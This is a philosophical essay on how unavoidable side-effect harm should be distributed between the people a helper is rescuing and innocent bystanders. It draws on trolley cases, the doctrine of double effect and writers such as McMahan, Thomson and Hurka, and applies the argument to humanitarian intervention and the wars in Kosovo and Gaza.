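# Distributing unavoidable harm between the people helped and innocent bystanders

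## What is the problem, and which ideas does it need?

The moral problem of distributing unavoidable harm arises when someone can help others only by an act that also harms an innocent person as a side effect, and can choose whether the harm falls on the people being helped or on bystanders. Philosophers have debated this choice mostly in writing about self-defence and war, especially wars that outside states fight to rescue a persecuted population. McMahan's *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants*, for instance, starts from NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo. Engineers face a similar choice when they program a self-driving car that could avoid a collision by swerving onto a pavement where people may be walking, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*.

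### A rescue with a choice of victim

In *Justifying Harm*, Rodin (2011) describes a man who rushes to save an infant teetering at the edge of a precipice. On the way he knocks down an innocent bystander, leaving him with painful but short-lived bruises on his ribs. Few people would tell the man not to attempt the rescue.

Now suppose the rescuer can reach the infant by either of two paths. On the first, he will knock the bystander down and bruise the bystander's ribs. On the second, he will miss the bystander but arrive at an awkward angle, so he will have to grip the infant hard round the chest to hold her, which will bruise her ribs instead. Either way the infant lives, and the bruises hurt as much and heal as fast, but the rescuer has to decide who gets them. Nobody pushed the infant towards the edge, and the bystander merely happened to be standing there.

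The problem involves three separate questions. The first is whether the rescuer may act at all, and he plainly may, because the infant's life matters far more than a few bruises. The second is who should get the bruises, which that comparison doesn't settle, because both paths save the same life and cause the same harm. The third is who owes what to whom afterwards. Rodin thinks that the bystander in the original case can claim an apology or some compensation, even though the rescuer acted rightly, and *Compensating beneficiaries* treats this third question as a problem in its own right. A rescuer who is right to act may still bruise the wrong person, and even if he bruises the right person, that person may still be owed something.

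### What the trolley cases explain

Much of the vocabulary for these questions comes from a family of thought experiments about runaway trams. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, Foot (1967) imagined a driver who cannot stop such a tram but can choose which of two tracks it takes. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone in its way. Foot thought we would say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also mean one death instead of five, but most people find it appalling.

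In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) gave the choice to a passer-by who can throw a switch to turn the trolley from five people toward one. She judged that the passer-by may do it, a view she gave up in 2008. In a companion case, the only way to stop the trolley is to shove a very heavy man off a footbridge into its path. Everyone Thomson asked about that case thought the shove was wrong.

On the footbridge, the heavy man's body stops the trolley, whereas at the switch, the workman on the side track contributes nothing to saving the five. Thomson tests for this difference by asking whether the agent could still save the five if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The agent could do so at the switch but not on the footbridge, so the heavy man is a means. A side effect, by contrast, is a harm that the agent foresees but neither aims at nor needs. Foot makes the same point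 with the tram driver, who would not go after the man on the track with a crowbar if the man survived by clinging to the tunnel wall. The judge, however, needs his victim dead, and would have to find another way to kill him if the hanging failed.

The doctrine of double effect, a principle from Catholic moral theology, builds on this distinction. Its defenders hold that a person may sometimes cause harm as a side effect when she may not cause the same harm as a means or an end. The good must be great enough to make up for the harm, and on plausible versions, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent must also look for less harmful alternatives. Thomson's discussion of another of Foot's cases shows that classifying a harm as a side effect does not settle whether causing it is permissible. Doctors could save five patients by manufacturing a gas, but the process would release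 lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient whom they cannot move. The sixth patient's death would be a side effect, but Thomson still thinks it clear that the doctors may not proceed.

Foot came to prefer a different explanation, based on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. People have a stricter duty not to injure others than to aid them. The tram driver will injure someone whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would have to injure someone in order to aid others, which is much harder to justify. This distinction is not the same as the one between means and side effects. A person can allow harm as a means, such as by letting a child drown to inherit the child's money, and a motorist can do harm unintentionally by killing a pedestrian in an accident.

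Thomson's passer-by is a problem for Foot's explanation, because he kills one person if he throws the switch and merely lets five die if he does not. Yet the distinction between doing and allowing harm still seems to matter. In Frances Kamm's variant, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* discusses, there are five people on each track, and it seems clear that the passer-by must not divert the trolley. If doing and allowing harm were morally equivalent, either choice would be permissible. McMahan, in *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* (1994), draws the general lesson that there is a strong presumption against shifting a harm from one person to another, even when someone is bound to suffer it, because shifting a harm normally counts as doing harm and leaving it in place as allowing it.

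Two further ideas concern the victim's rights. Suppose that the person on the footbridge set the trolley going out of malice and climbed up there to watch the five die. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, thinks it permissible to topple her into its path, because her own wrongful act has made it unavoidable that someone will die, and so justice requires that it be her. She is liable to the harm, which means that through her own conduct she has lost the right not to suffer it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) sets out rival accounts of what makes a person liable. On one, she must be blameworthy for the danger; on another, she must be morally responsible for it, as a careful driver might be whose car goes out of control; on a third, she need only be its cause. Philosophers disagree less about what follows from liability. Harming a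 liable person within the limits of her liability does not wrong her, and she has no claim to compensation. Rodin adds that the harms to several liable people do not add up against the defender, so that if fifty villains attack one victim, all fifty are liable to be killed.

The workman on the side track has done nothing to lose his rights, so the passer-by may kill him only if five lives matter enough to override them. This is a lesser-evil justification. On the common view, as McMahan describes it, the harm prevented must be substantially greater than the harm inflicted. The victim may also have a claim to compensation. Thomson says that the passer-by makes the workman give up his life for a rescue he did not volunteer for, which wrongs him even if it is permissible.

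### What the trolley cases leave open

None of this settles which path the rescuer at the precipice should take. In the trolley cases, the one person gains nothing from the rescue, and diverting the harm to that person is justified because one person dies instead of five. The agent also can't save the five in a way that makes one of them bear the harm, so the question of whether they should bear it doesn't arise.

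A small change to the switch case raises the problem. Suppose the passer-by can save all five in either of two ways. He can pull an emergency brake, which will throw up a stone and break the leg of one of the five, or he can send the trolley into a siding, where it will stop but break the leg of the one workman there. The distinctions used in the original cases don't settle which he should choose. Both options save five lives and break one leg, so the balance of good over evil is the same. In both, the broken leg is a side effect and the passer-by does the harm himself. No one is liable. The presumption against shifting harm gives no obvious guidance either, because no one was already going to suffer the broken leg.

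*Distributing Death in Humanitarian Interventions* (Christie 2017) presents the same choice in a case of defence. Jones is wrongfully trying to kill Smith. Defender can save Smith by shooting Jones, but her shot will put either Brown or Black, both innocent, at risk of paralysis, depending on its angle. If she doesn't shoot, there is a significant risk that Jones will go on to kill Brown, and this risk is greater than the risk of her shot killing Brown. Black is in no danger from Jones.

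The case supplies most of the terms the problem needs:

- Defender is the helper, a third party who acts for someone else and chooses where the side effect falls.
- Smith is the beneficiary, the person for whose sake she acts.
- Brown is an expected beneficiary, since the shot lowers his overall risk of harm even after one counts the new risk that it creates. He remains one if he is unlucky and the bullet hits him.
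- Black is a bystander, an innocent person who neither caused the danger nor stands to gain from the act that averts it. (Thomson uses the word differently: her "bystander at the switch" is the helper.)

Defender cannot justify angling the shot towards Brown by appealing to liability, because Brown has not forfeited anything, or to the lesser evil, because the harm is no smaller if it falls on him. As Christie points out, any reason to do so would have to be a third kind of justification, based only on Brown's position in the chain of events. Brown's immunity, meaning the strength of his moral protection against harm, would then be weaker than Black's through no act of his own. McMahan has defended a claim of this kind, but Christie doubts it.

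Another innocent party whose position might matter is the innocent threat, a person who endangers someone else through no choice or fault of her own. In Robert Nozick's standard example, the wind blows a woman down a well, and she will crush a man trapped at the bottom unless he first destroys her with a ray gun. Thomson later argued that he may do so, because she will otherwise violate his right not to be killed. Michael Otsuka replied that she is no more responsible for the danger than a bystander would be, and that the man must treat her as one. The dispute bears on distribution because a third party who intervenes may have to choose between harming the woman and harming the man the intervention is meant to save.

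### When a harm is unavoidable

A harm counts as unavoidable here if every option that achieves the aim harms someone innocent and giving up the aim would be worse. The helper can always walk away, but she has no acceptable way to keep every innocent person from harm.

The first half of the definition is a test of necessity, which McMahan explains as comparing an act with the other means of reaching the same goal. If the rescuer at the precipice could go round the bystander, hold the infant gently and still be in time, there would be no unavoidable harm to distribute, and he would wrong whomever he bruised. Only options the helper really has should count. An expert karate blow that the victim cannot perform does not make other defensive force unnecessary, and neither does a trapdoor that nobody could have known about.

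Whether a harm is unavoidable can depend on how the aim is described. In an example of Helen Frowe's, two trolleys are each heading for five people, and a passer-by has time to divert only one. Diverting the first would kill a workman, while diverting the second would send it down an empty track. The workman's death is unavoidable if the aim is to save the first five, but avoidable if the aim is to save five lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the case as evidence that necessity covers alternative ends of equal or greater value. McMahan limits necessity to alternative means, but he allows that an act can be wrong because the agent could have achieved a much better end without greater harm or sacrifice. The broader description of the aim seems safer here, since a helper should not be able to make a harm unavoidable just by describing her goal narrowly.

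The second half of the definition is a test of proportionality, which compares the good an act does with the harm it does. The result can depend on who is harmed. McMahan notes that it might be proportionate to harm a person to spare that same person an only slightly greater harm, whereas harming one innocent person for another's sake is proportionate only if the gain is much larger. So if the rescuer could save the infant from a sprained wrist only by causing slightly less painful bruises, he might be justified in bruising her but not the bystander. Proportionality would then settle the choice between them without any principle of distribution. The problem arises in its pure form only when the benefit is large enough to justify the side effect whoever suffers it, as saving a life justifies bruising someone's ribs.

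### Four candidate answers

For cases of that kind there are four main proposals about who should bear the harm:

- The beneficiary should bear it, because the helper is acting for her sake.
- The innocent people involved should bear equal shares of it.
- A lottery should decide, so that each has the same chance of escaping.
- The helper should choose whichever option does the least harm in total, no matter who suffers it.

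The proposals give different answers when the options cause different amounts of harm. Suppose the grip would give the infant ten days of pain, the collision would give the bystander nine, and a third path would give each of them six. Someone who cares only about the total will pick the collision. Someone who believes in equal shares will take the third path, although it causes twelve days of pain in total. A lottery would decide whether the infant suffers her ten days or the bystander his nine. Some philosophers might use a lottery even when the harms are much more unequal. Thomson thought John Taurek might want Foot's tram driver to toss a coin, even with five lives at stake on one side and one on the other. Those who think the beneficiary should bear the harm will choose the grip if they can accept one extra day of pain to spare the bystander. According to Christie, defenders of this view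 in war accept somewhat more casualties among the people the intervention is meant to help.

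## How much harm may a person, or someone acting for her, put on a bystander?

The rescuer at the precipice may choose whose ribs to bruise only because bruises are minor compared with the loss of a life. If he could reach the infant only by trampling the bystander to death, most people would tell him to stop. So there is a limit to how much a rescuer may harm someone who gains nothing from the rescue, and it applies before the question of how to divide the harm. The limit is easiest to find by starting with a person saving herself.

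### Ducking, redirecting and creating a threat

Suppose someone throws a rock at a woman's head while a stranger is standing behind her. If she ducks, the rock will hit him. *Self-Defense and the Problem of the Innocent Attacker* classes ducking as allowing harm. Her body would have shielded the stranger if she had stayed upright, so by ducking she refuses to save him but does not attack him. She may generally duck, though not if she is to blame for the danger or wants the rock to hit him.

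Now suppose she bats the rock away with a tray, towards a stranger who was in no danger. She has redirected the threat, which usually counts as doing harm, so the presumption against shifting harm applies to her. The presumption is generally even stronger if she creates a new threat, for instance by shooting at the thrower when the bullet will also hit someone else. In 1994 McMahan thought a person's partiality to herself might sometimes permit redirection, as long as the harm to the other person did not exceed the harm she avoided by more than a certain amount.

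Thirty years later, in *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel's Invasion of Gaza, 2023–2024*, McMahan (2024) was more doubtful about partiality. He imagines a person who can stop a murderous attacker only by an act that will also kill an innocent bystander. He thinks she must not do it, although she would have a good excuse if she did. He accepts that people may favour themselves when choosing whom to save, so she could save her own life rather than the lives of two strangers. But he thinks the constraint against killing the bystander is stronger than any duty to save those strangers, and that she has no extra moral reason to override it just because the life at stake is her own. McMahan says most people share his view that a person may not kill even one bystander as a side effect of saving her own life. Nancy Davis and Jonathan Quong have defended the opposite view.

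She may still do a bystander some harm. In a case from *Necessity and Other-Defence*, Victim is standing on a trapdoor above a swamp full of crocodiles, and Villain is about to pull the lever. Victim can save himself only by shoving Villain into an innocent bystander, who will fall and lose two toes to a crocodile. Victim may shove him because losing two toes is so much less bad than losing a life. Victim may also turn a trolley that would kill him onto a track where it will break someone's leg, but not onto one where it will kill five people.

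It is hard to say how much greater the prevented harm must be. McMahan tries to infer the ratio from the trolley case. He presumes that philosophers chose five lives against one to make the killing barely proportionate, so killing one to save four would be disproportionate. This is weak evidence, since Foot may have picked five only because it is clearly more than one.

There is a limit to how much a person may harm bystanders, even if she takes care to avoid harming them. Writing about Gaza, Michael Walzer has argued that an army meets its moral obligations if it doesn't intend to kill civilians and takes positive steps to minimize their deaths. McMahan replies with the case of a woman who can prevent one murder only by throwing a grenade into a crowd. She doesn't intend to kill any bystanders and takes the only precaution she can, at some risk to herself, but the grenade still kills a hundred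 of them. She meets both of Walzer's conditions, yet she plainly should not have thrown it.

### Thomson's argument that one must pay the cost oneself

The passer-by at the switch seems to stay within the limit, because he saves five people and kills one. Thomson's reasons for deciding in "Turning the Trolley" (2008) that he doesn't are about who pays for a good deed. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, and Shaver (2011), in *Thomson’s Trolley Switch*, both set out the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

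1. Give the passer-by a third option. He can let the five die, turn the trolley to the right and kill a workman, or turn it to the left, where he himself is standing, and die.
2. He may not turn it onto the workman. Thomson's principle is that someone who wants to do a good deed, and is able to bear its cost, may normally do it only if he "pays the cost himself".
3. He need not turn it onto himself. Dying for five strangers is admirable, but morality doesn't demand it.
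4. So if he is unwilling to die, he must let the five die.
5. Now take away the third option. If the passer-by would not have turned the trolley onto himself, he cannot "decently regard himself as entitled" to make the workman pay instead.
6. If he would have turned it onto himself, he still may not turn it onto the workman, who has not agreed to die, because he has the permissible alternative of doing nothing.
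7. So the passer-by may not turn the trolley, whatever he would have been willing to do.

The tram driver is in a different position, because he will kill the five if he does nothing. Thomson compares him to a motorist whose brakes fail. If the motorist takes his hands off the wheel and runs five people down, he can't claim that he merely let them die. She therefore thinks the driver must steer towards the one, even if he would not have steered towards himself. On this view, Foot's distinction between killing and letting die explains all the cases, so there is no trolley problem left to solve.

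Shaver objects to the fifth step. Suppose the passer-by could save the five by blackening someone's toenail, but is so selfish that he would not accept a blackened toenail himself. He can hardly feel entitled to blacken someone else's, but he must do it if that is the only way to save five lives. Similarly, a president who dodged the draft as a young man may have no standing to send others to war, but whether the country should have a draft depends on the reasons for and against it. The passer-by's unwillingness reflects on his character, but people of poor character can still do the right thing. The passer-by could also hand the decision to somebody who would have been willing to die, and the fifth step would not apply to her.

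The sixth step is no stronger. Doing nothing also has a terrible result, and most people who approve of turning the trolley already knew that the workman does not consent. If his lack of consent settled the matter, Thomson would not have needed the third track.

A better version of the argument leaves out willingness and holds that a person may impose a cost on a bystander only if she would have had a duty to bear that cost herself. This gives the right answer about the toenail and still protects the workman. Shaver objects that we are surer about the switch than about this principle. He adds that if the reason the passer-by need not die is that morality lets him give his own life extra weight, it does not follow that he must spare the workman. A defender could answer that the workman is equally free not to die for strangers, and that the passer-by takes this freedom away from him. This seems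 to be what gives Thomson's argument its force, but it amounts to saying that the workman has a right to his life. Believers in lesser-evil justifications already accept that right and think that five lives can override it.

Kamm challenges the contrast between drivers and passers-by. Suppose the driver is thrown from his trolley and lands beside a switch. If he did nothing at that moment, he would only be letting the five die, but Kamm thinks he may turn the trolley. She also thinks a driver still at the controls may not press a button that topples a man from a bridge to stop the trolley, although he would be killing one person instead of five. If she is right about the second case, the distinction between killing and letting die can't be the whole explanation, because it also matters how the one person comes to be killed.

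Frowe disagrees with Thomson in *Lesser-Evil Justifications for Harming*, arguing that the passer-by must turn the trolley. People ordinarily have a duty to rescue others unless doing so would require too great a sacrifice or violate someone's rights. Throwing a switch requires little sacrifice. If the passer-by has a lesser-evil justification, killing the workman overrides the workman's right without violating it. Neither exception then applies, so the passer-by must save the five.

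This doesn't refute Thomson, who denies that the passer-by has such a justification, but it shows that her sixth step assumes doing nothing is permissible. If Frowe is right, doing nothing is impermissible whenever saving five lives justifies killing one. Thomson and Frowe both reject the common view that the passer-by may turn the trolley but need not. Gordon-Solmon (2023), in *How (and How Not) to Defend Lesser-Evil Options*, discusses how to defend that view against Frowe. One possible defence is that having killed someone is a heavy lifelong burden, though it isn't obvious that this burden is heavy enough to excuse letting five people die.

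### Does acting for someone else widen the permission?

A helper might think that her duty to the person she is protecting entitles her to put more harm on bystanders. Asa Kasher and the Israeli general Amos Yadlin made an argument of this kind in 2005. They claimed that a state has stronger duties to people under its effective control than to others, so it need not endanger its soldiers to spare bystanders in areas it does not control.

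McMahan answers with an analogy in which his mother sends him on a dangerous errand. She has a special duty to protect him, so she tells him to do all he can to stay safe, even if this harms bystanders as a side effect. He could not justify himself to an injured stranger by explaining that the injury helped his mother do her duty. He may do to strangers exactly what he could have done if he had been an orphan. Kasher and Yadlin's view also implies, oddly, that fighters without a state could never claim the same priority for their own lives, however just their cause.

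Perhaps Kasher and Yadlin meant only that a state may not demand that its citizens die for foreigners. McMahan thinks this reading would not help their argument, because a burden too great for a state to force on its own citizens for their own defence is certainly too great to force on outsiders. This reasoning resembles the better version of Thomson's argument, but it is more convincing here because the citizens stand to gain from the defence and the outsiders do not.

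McMahan generalizes from cases like these that a helper defending someone may cause innocent bystanders no more harm than that person could permissibly cause in defending herself. If she may not kill a bystander to save her own life, her helper may not do so either.

The rule limits the harm a helper may impose, but it doesn't mean that she may act only when the victim may. *Necessity and Other-Defence* describes a man stuck on a trolley track who could save himself only by diverting the trolley towards five people. He must let it hit him. But if a rescuer can send the trolley down a third track, where it will merely bruise one person, she may do so and has a duty to. The rule also doesn't settle whether the person helped or a bystander should bear the harm when the helper can choose between them.

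### Children and compatriots

The hardest cases for the rule are those in which the helper has a special tie to the person in danger. Hurka, in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, imagines an attacker whom a third party can stop only with a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. If the third party is a stranger to everyone involved, he is arguably not permitted to throw it. But Hurka thinks the victim's father is permitted to, even if the grenade will kill more than one bystander.

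Hurka considers the objection that partiality is legitimate only in giving benefits, so that a father may save his daughter rather than five strangers but may not kill anyone to save her. He replies that this would rule out too much. A father may not kill one stranger to give her organs to five dying daughters, so if all killing were morally alike, an army could not kill a few enemy civilians even to save many of its own. Hurka argues that the morally important difference is whether the agent aims at the victims or harms them only as a side effect.

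This reply shows that killing bystanders as a side effect can be easier to justify than killing them as a means, but not that the killer may favour his own side. Someone completely impartial can also accept a few deaths as a side effect of saving many people. The case for partiality therefore rests on the intuition about the father, which Thomson did not share. In a 1991 article she denied that a person may kill a bystander to defend herself or someone she loves.

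Even Hurka thinks that if the father may let ten strangers drown to save his daughter, he may kill only some smaller number as a side effect of saving her. Hurka gives governments a similar but weaker permission to count their own civilians' lives for somewhat more than those of enemy civilians, though he can't say how much more. He does not extend this preference to soldiers, because volunteers have accepted a risk that enemy civilians have not. He would weigh soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives roughly equally.

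McMahan shares the intuition about parents but is uneasy about it. In his paper on combatants and noncombatants, he wrote that a parent who unavoidably kills a bystander while saving her child seems to have more than an excuse. He was not sure what to say about this, except that such cases are rare in war. By 2024 he was calling the idea a "special relations justification". He explained that a parent's moral reason to save her child is much stronger than her moral reason to save a stranger or her prudential reason to save herself. He thought this might well make it permissible to kill one bystander, though he was not confident, and he doubted that it could make killing two permissible.

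If he is right, his rule has a strange exception, because a daughter holding the grenade would have to let the attacker kill her, while her father could throw it on her behalf. This is consistent with the errand example, in which a mother's duty doesn't permit her son to injure a stranger, because the father who throws the grenade is acting on his own duty. But McMahan also asked what the son could say to the stranger he injured, and the father has no better answer, since the bystander's claim not to be killed surely doesn't depend on whether the person with the grenade has a daughter in danger.

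Weaker ties seem to justify much less. McMahan says that a paid bodyguard may not kill even one bystander to save his employer. Of these helpers, the bodyguard is the most like an AI agent acting for a user, since he has a job to do but no family tie. McMahan also imagines an American soldier in occupied Germany after the Second World War who sees a criminal about to kill an American girl. The soldier can stop him only by an act that will also kill two German girls. The soldier has a professional duty to defend Americans and shares a nationality with the girl, but McMahan cannot believe that the two together would justify the killing.

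For the sake of argument, McMahan then supposes that Israeli soldiers may kill five Gazan civilians as a side effect of saving one Israeli civilian, which is twenty-five times as permissive as requiring them to save five people for each one they kill. He argues that even this permission would not justify the operation that freed four hostages from the Nuseirat refugee camp in June 2024. Gaza's Health Ministry reported 274 Palestinian deaths, and the Israeli army reported fewer than 100. McMahan assumes that 150 of the dead were civilians, or about 37 for each hostage. It was also not certain that the hostages would otherwise have died.

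In *Proportionality and Necessity in Israel’s Invasion of Gaza*, Lucas (2025) objects that McMahan reduces the bond between a state and its citizens to shared nationality. In Lucas's view, protecting its people is a core function of any political community, and its citizens share a collective fate. He also argues from reciprocity that Hamas can hardly complain when Israel gives priority to its citizens' lives, because Hamas has exploited the high value Israel places on them, for example by exchanging one soldier for 1,027 prisoners. Finally, he thinks proportionality should consider goods such as sovereignty and deterrence as well as the number of lives saved.

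The last point is the strongest. Hurka, too, thinks that a nation may fight an invader who would kill nobody if it surrendered. But the point concerns which benefits count, and it doesn't show that a soldier may kill more bystanders because the people he is saving are his compatriots. The argument from reciprocity may weaken Hamas's standing to complain, but the civilians who would die made no such bargain. Lucas's first objection also overlooks McMahan's examples of the bodyguard and the soldier, which test whether a duty to protect adds anything to nationality. In *Israel's War Against Gazans*, McMahan (2025) stands by his original claims.

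### When someone else could do it with less harm

Inflicting a harm below the ceiling can still be wrong if another person could avert the same danger with less harm. Suppose that X can stop an attack by inflicting either five or ten units of harm, while Y can stop it by inflicting either three or four. *Necessity and Other-Defence* argues that nobody may inflict more than three units as long as Y is able and willing to act. It rejects assessing X's and Y's options separately, which would allow X to inflict five.

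The argument is that defensive harm is justified only by what it prevents. How much harm is necessary already depends on things outside the defender's control, such as the attacker's strength or whether a weapon is within reach, and there is no good reason to treat a nearby rescuer differently. So if a rescuer can pull Villain away from the lever without touching the bystander, Victim must leave the defence to her, even though destroying two of the bystander's toes to save his own life would have been proportionate. The same holds if the rescuer's method would destroy one toe of a different bystander, because both bystanders are equally innocent and losing one toe is a smaller harm than losing two.

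This requirement applies only to people who are trying to avert the same threat. Suppose two villains are each about to kill a victim, in different places, and a rescuer can reach only one of them. She can save the first victim by killing his attacker or the second by breaking his attacker's finger. On the paper's view, she may toss a coin to give each victim a chance. Kieran Oberman describes her aim more broadly, as saving a life, and thinks she should break the finger. The coin toss is easier to accept because she would harm only villains. If she had to kill a bystander to save the first victim, tossing a coin would risk an innocent person's life for the sake of fairness between the victims.

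People in danger often can't tell whether help will arrive in time. A man in the path of a trolley that will kill him need not wait for a rescuer who may come too late, even if diverting the trolley himself will break a bystander's leg. If the trolley would only break his own legs, and diverting it would break a bystander's foot, he may have to wait and take the risk, because his legs will heal and the bystander is certainly innocent. A helper may also have a duty to get someone better placed to act. Even if a country's only way to stop a rogue state by itself is an invasion that would kill many innocent people, the invasion may be unnecessary if the country could persuade another to stop the state by diplomatic pressure.

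## Should the person who is helped bear the cost of the help?

A helper may have to choose between a method that harms the person she is helping and one that harms a bystander just as much. McMahan argues that she should choose the method that harms the person she is helping, even if the harm to the bystander would be within the permissible limit. Several philosophers have defended versions of this claim, called the beneficiary principle, but it faces serious objections.

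### A broken arm and a hundred hostages

In McMahan's simplest case, Villain is about to make Victim lose a limb. Defender has two equally effective ways to stop him, but one will break Victim's arm and the other will break the arm of Bystander, who has nothing to do with the attack. McMahan thinks Defender clearly ought to break Victim's arm. Victim would suffer the break for his own sake and still be better off than if Defender had not intervened, whereas Bystander would be made worse off for someone else's sake.

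Victim could afterwards demand compensation from Villain but not from Defender, while Bystander could demand it from Defender if Villain didn't pay. But McMahan thinks Victim might then have to pay on Defender's behalf, and so bear the cost after all.

McMahan also considers a case in which Villain has already beaten Victim, who can now save his limb only by breaking either his own arm or Bystander's. Nobody will ever compensate Bystander. McMahan thinks Victim may not break her arm on the grounds that he has already suffered enough and she must take her fair share. Since a helper may do no more to bystanders than the person she is helping may do, Defender may not break Bystander's arm for him either. Breaking one person's arm to save another's limb might be proportionate if there were no other way, but Victim's limb can be saved by breaking his own arm instead.

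In the second main case, the government under attack in a just humanitarian intervention imprisons a hundred innocent civilians and announces that it will kill fifty of them, chosen at random, as a reprisal. The intervening soldiers have only two ways to prevent this. One will kill five of the hostages as a side effect, and the other will kill five neutral civilians. McMahan thinks the soldiers should choose the operation that kills five hostages. That operation raises each hostage's chance of survival from 50 to 95 percent, whereas the neutral civilians gain nothing from either operation.

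This case is harder than the broken arm case, in which Victim is certain to end up better off. Here five hostages die, and because the government would have chosen its victims at random, there is about a 97 percent chance that at least one of them would have lived if the soldiers had stayed away. McMahan admits that the intuition is weaker here, but he thinks the reasoning still holds. In his view, the people who stand to gain from a defence should bear its risks, even if some of them turn out to be unlucky.

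The argument depends on the hostages being expected beneficiaries, which they are only if their risk of harm is reduced. A civilian isn't an expected beneficiary of a war just because the soldiers will hand out lollipops before the fighting, or even because the war will make her rich enough to outweigh a tiny risk of death. Whether improving someone's prospects beforehand can justify her death afterwards is a separate question.

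### Øverland, Draper and Frowe

According to Christie, Gerhard Øverland arrived at a similar view independently. Øverland argued that civilians living under a murderous regime have good reason to accept some risk to get rid of it. He was mainly comparing these civilians with the soldiers who come to free them, and he concluded that soldiers need to take less risk in a humanitarian intervention than in a war of self-defence.

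Kai Draper puts the argument in terms of compensation. At the start of a war of liberation, each civilian has a small chance of dying in it and a large chance of enjoying its benefits. Draper thinks the large chance more than makes up for the small one, even for those the war will kill. He also thinks a helper may expose a beneficiary to the risk despite the beneficiary's objection, if that objection is irrational.

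Frowe applies the principle to wars of national self-defence. If soldiers can choose between tactics that endanger their own civilians and tactics that endanger civilians on the aggressor's side, they should endanger their own, because their own civilians stand to gain. McMahan similarly thinks that if soldiers can defend their country equally well by an attack that kills a few fellow citizens or by one that kills the same number of neutral civilians, they should kill their fellow citizens. He expects many people to find this unacceptable, but argues that the soldiers' duty to protect compatriots doesn't increase the harm they may do to bystanders. Bowen (2021), in *Humanitarian Intervention, Other-Defense, and Consent*, notes that Frowe endorsed McMahan's argument in passing in 2014 but seemed more sceptical by 2020.

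The conclusion about compatriots applies only when the soldiers have an effective option that puts the harm on the people they are defending. Often they don't, and must either let the enemy kill their fellow citizens or save them by killing neutral civilians. McMahan says that the beneficiary principle has no role in that choice, which depends on the ceiling on harm to bystanders.

McMahan also tests the principle against the war in Kosovo, where NATO intervened to protect ethnic Albanians from Serbian forces. Suppose NATO could have protected them equally well by killing some Albanian civilians or the same number of Serbian civilians, who were in no danger from their own army. The principle seems to favour killing the Albanians, which looks like a further injustice to people already being persecuted. McMahan suspects we react this way because we think many Serbian civilians were complicit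 in the persecution and so may have been liable to some harm. He therefore replaces the Serbs with Greeks or Bulgarians. It then seems wrong to kill them to spare an equal number of Albanians. The substitution is a fair test because it removes the question of complicity and leaves the Albanians as badly treated as before.

### Why the principle needs a justification of its own

Defenders of the principle appeal to the facts that would make it rational for a beneficiary to accept the risk, whether or not she has accepted it. They don't appeal to actual agreement, because nobody has asked the hostages, and an intervening army couldn't get the agreement of everyone it endangered. Christie points out that if the hostages had agreed, they would have waived their right not to be exposed to the risk, and it wouldn't matter whether they were beneficiaries.

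Bowen thinks an actual refusal still matters. In one of his cases, an attacker has a 99 percent chance of paralysing a man from the waist down unless a rescuer shoots the attacker. The shot has a 5 percent chance of leaving the man without the use of an arm. The man understands this and refuses the rescue. Bowen thinks the rescuer would wrong him by shooting, even though the shot is in his interest. He draws on Jonathan Parry's idea that each of us can forbid others to use our good to justify what they do. If a beneficiary refuses help, the helper may no longer count the benefit to her as a reason for harming her, so Bowen concludes that she should have the same protection as a bystander. He would therefore reject Draper's view about irrational objectors.

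This gives beneficiaries an incentive to refuse help. A hostage who knew that the rescue would go ahead for the others' sake could refuse it, be rescued anyway and face less of the risk. Bowen concedes that this would be wrong, but he thinks her refusal would still be valid, just as a person's consent to being touched is valid even if he has promised his partner not to give it. His view is plausible for a hostage who truly doesn't want the soldiers to come, but much less so for one who wants to be rescued and objects only to bearing the risk, since she isn't asking anyone to disregard her good.

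Liability doesn't explain the principle either. Neither Victim nor the hostages have done anything to lose their rights. The rescue also becomes harder to justify as more hostages die, which would not be true if they were liable. An operation that killed sixty of them would be worse for them than no operation.

A lesser-evil justification also favours neither of Defender's options, since each saves Victim's limb and breaks one person's arm as a side effect. Because the limb is saved whichever arm is broken, it can make up for Victim's broken arm, and so make that the smaller evil, only if it matters that the gain and the loss go to the same person. The beneficiary principle was meant to establish that this matters.

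So the principle has to rest only on the beneficiary's position, which is the third kind of justification that Christie doubts. The principle is less puzzling if immunity is relative to a particular act. Suppose Defender were rescuing a stranger and could do so only by breaking Victim's arm or Bystander's. Victim would gain nothing from that rescue, so Defender would have no reason to break Victim's arm rather than Bystander's. When McMahan says that bystanders are more immune than beneficiaries, he means that soldiers may impose the risks of their action on its beneficiaries in a wider range of cases than on bystanders, not that harming people in need of help is easier to justify in general.

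### What the hostages would prefer

If the principle depends on what beneficiaries have reason to accept, one can object that the hostages have even more reason to want somebody else to take the risk. The table shows the hostages' prospects in McMahan's case.

| | No rescue | Rescue that kills five hostages | Rescue that kills five neutral civilians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each hostage's chance of survival | 50% | 95% | 100% |
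| The five neutral civilians | Live | Live | Die |

A rational hostage would accept a 5 percent risk of death if she couldn't be rescued without it. But although someone has to bear the risk, it doesn't have to be her. The hostages would choose the operation that kills neutral civilians instead, so nobody can presume that they would consent to the one that kills five of them when both are available.

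This objection defeats any version of the principle that relies on presumed consent alone. A better version separates what people would prefer from what they can fairly complain about. Victim would presumably prefer Defender to break Bystander's arm, but hardly anyone thinks that settles the matter. Victim can decide only for himself. He can accept a broken arm to save his limb, or decline the rescue, but he can't accept a broken arm on Bystander's behalf. Similarly, the hostages can accept a risk to themselves but have no authority to accept one for the neutral civilians.

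The table also shows who would have a complaint. Compared with no rescue, the operation that kills five hostages improves every hostage's prospects and does not harm the neutral civilians. The other operation raises each hostage's chance of survival by a further five points, but only by killing five civilians who would otherwise have lived. Those five could object that the soldiers had made them worse off for the sake of others. A hostage facing the 5 percent risk could object only that the soldiers had not helped her even more by harming someone else.

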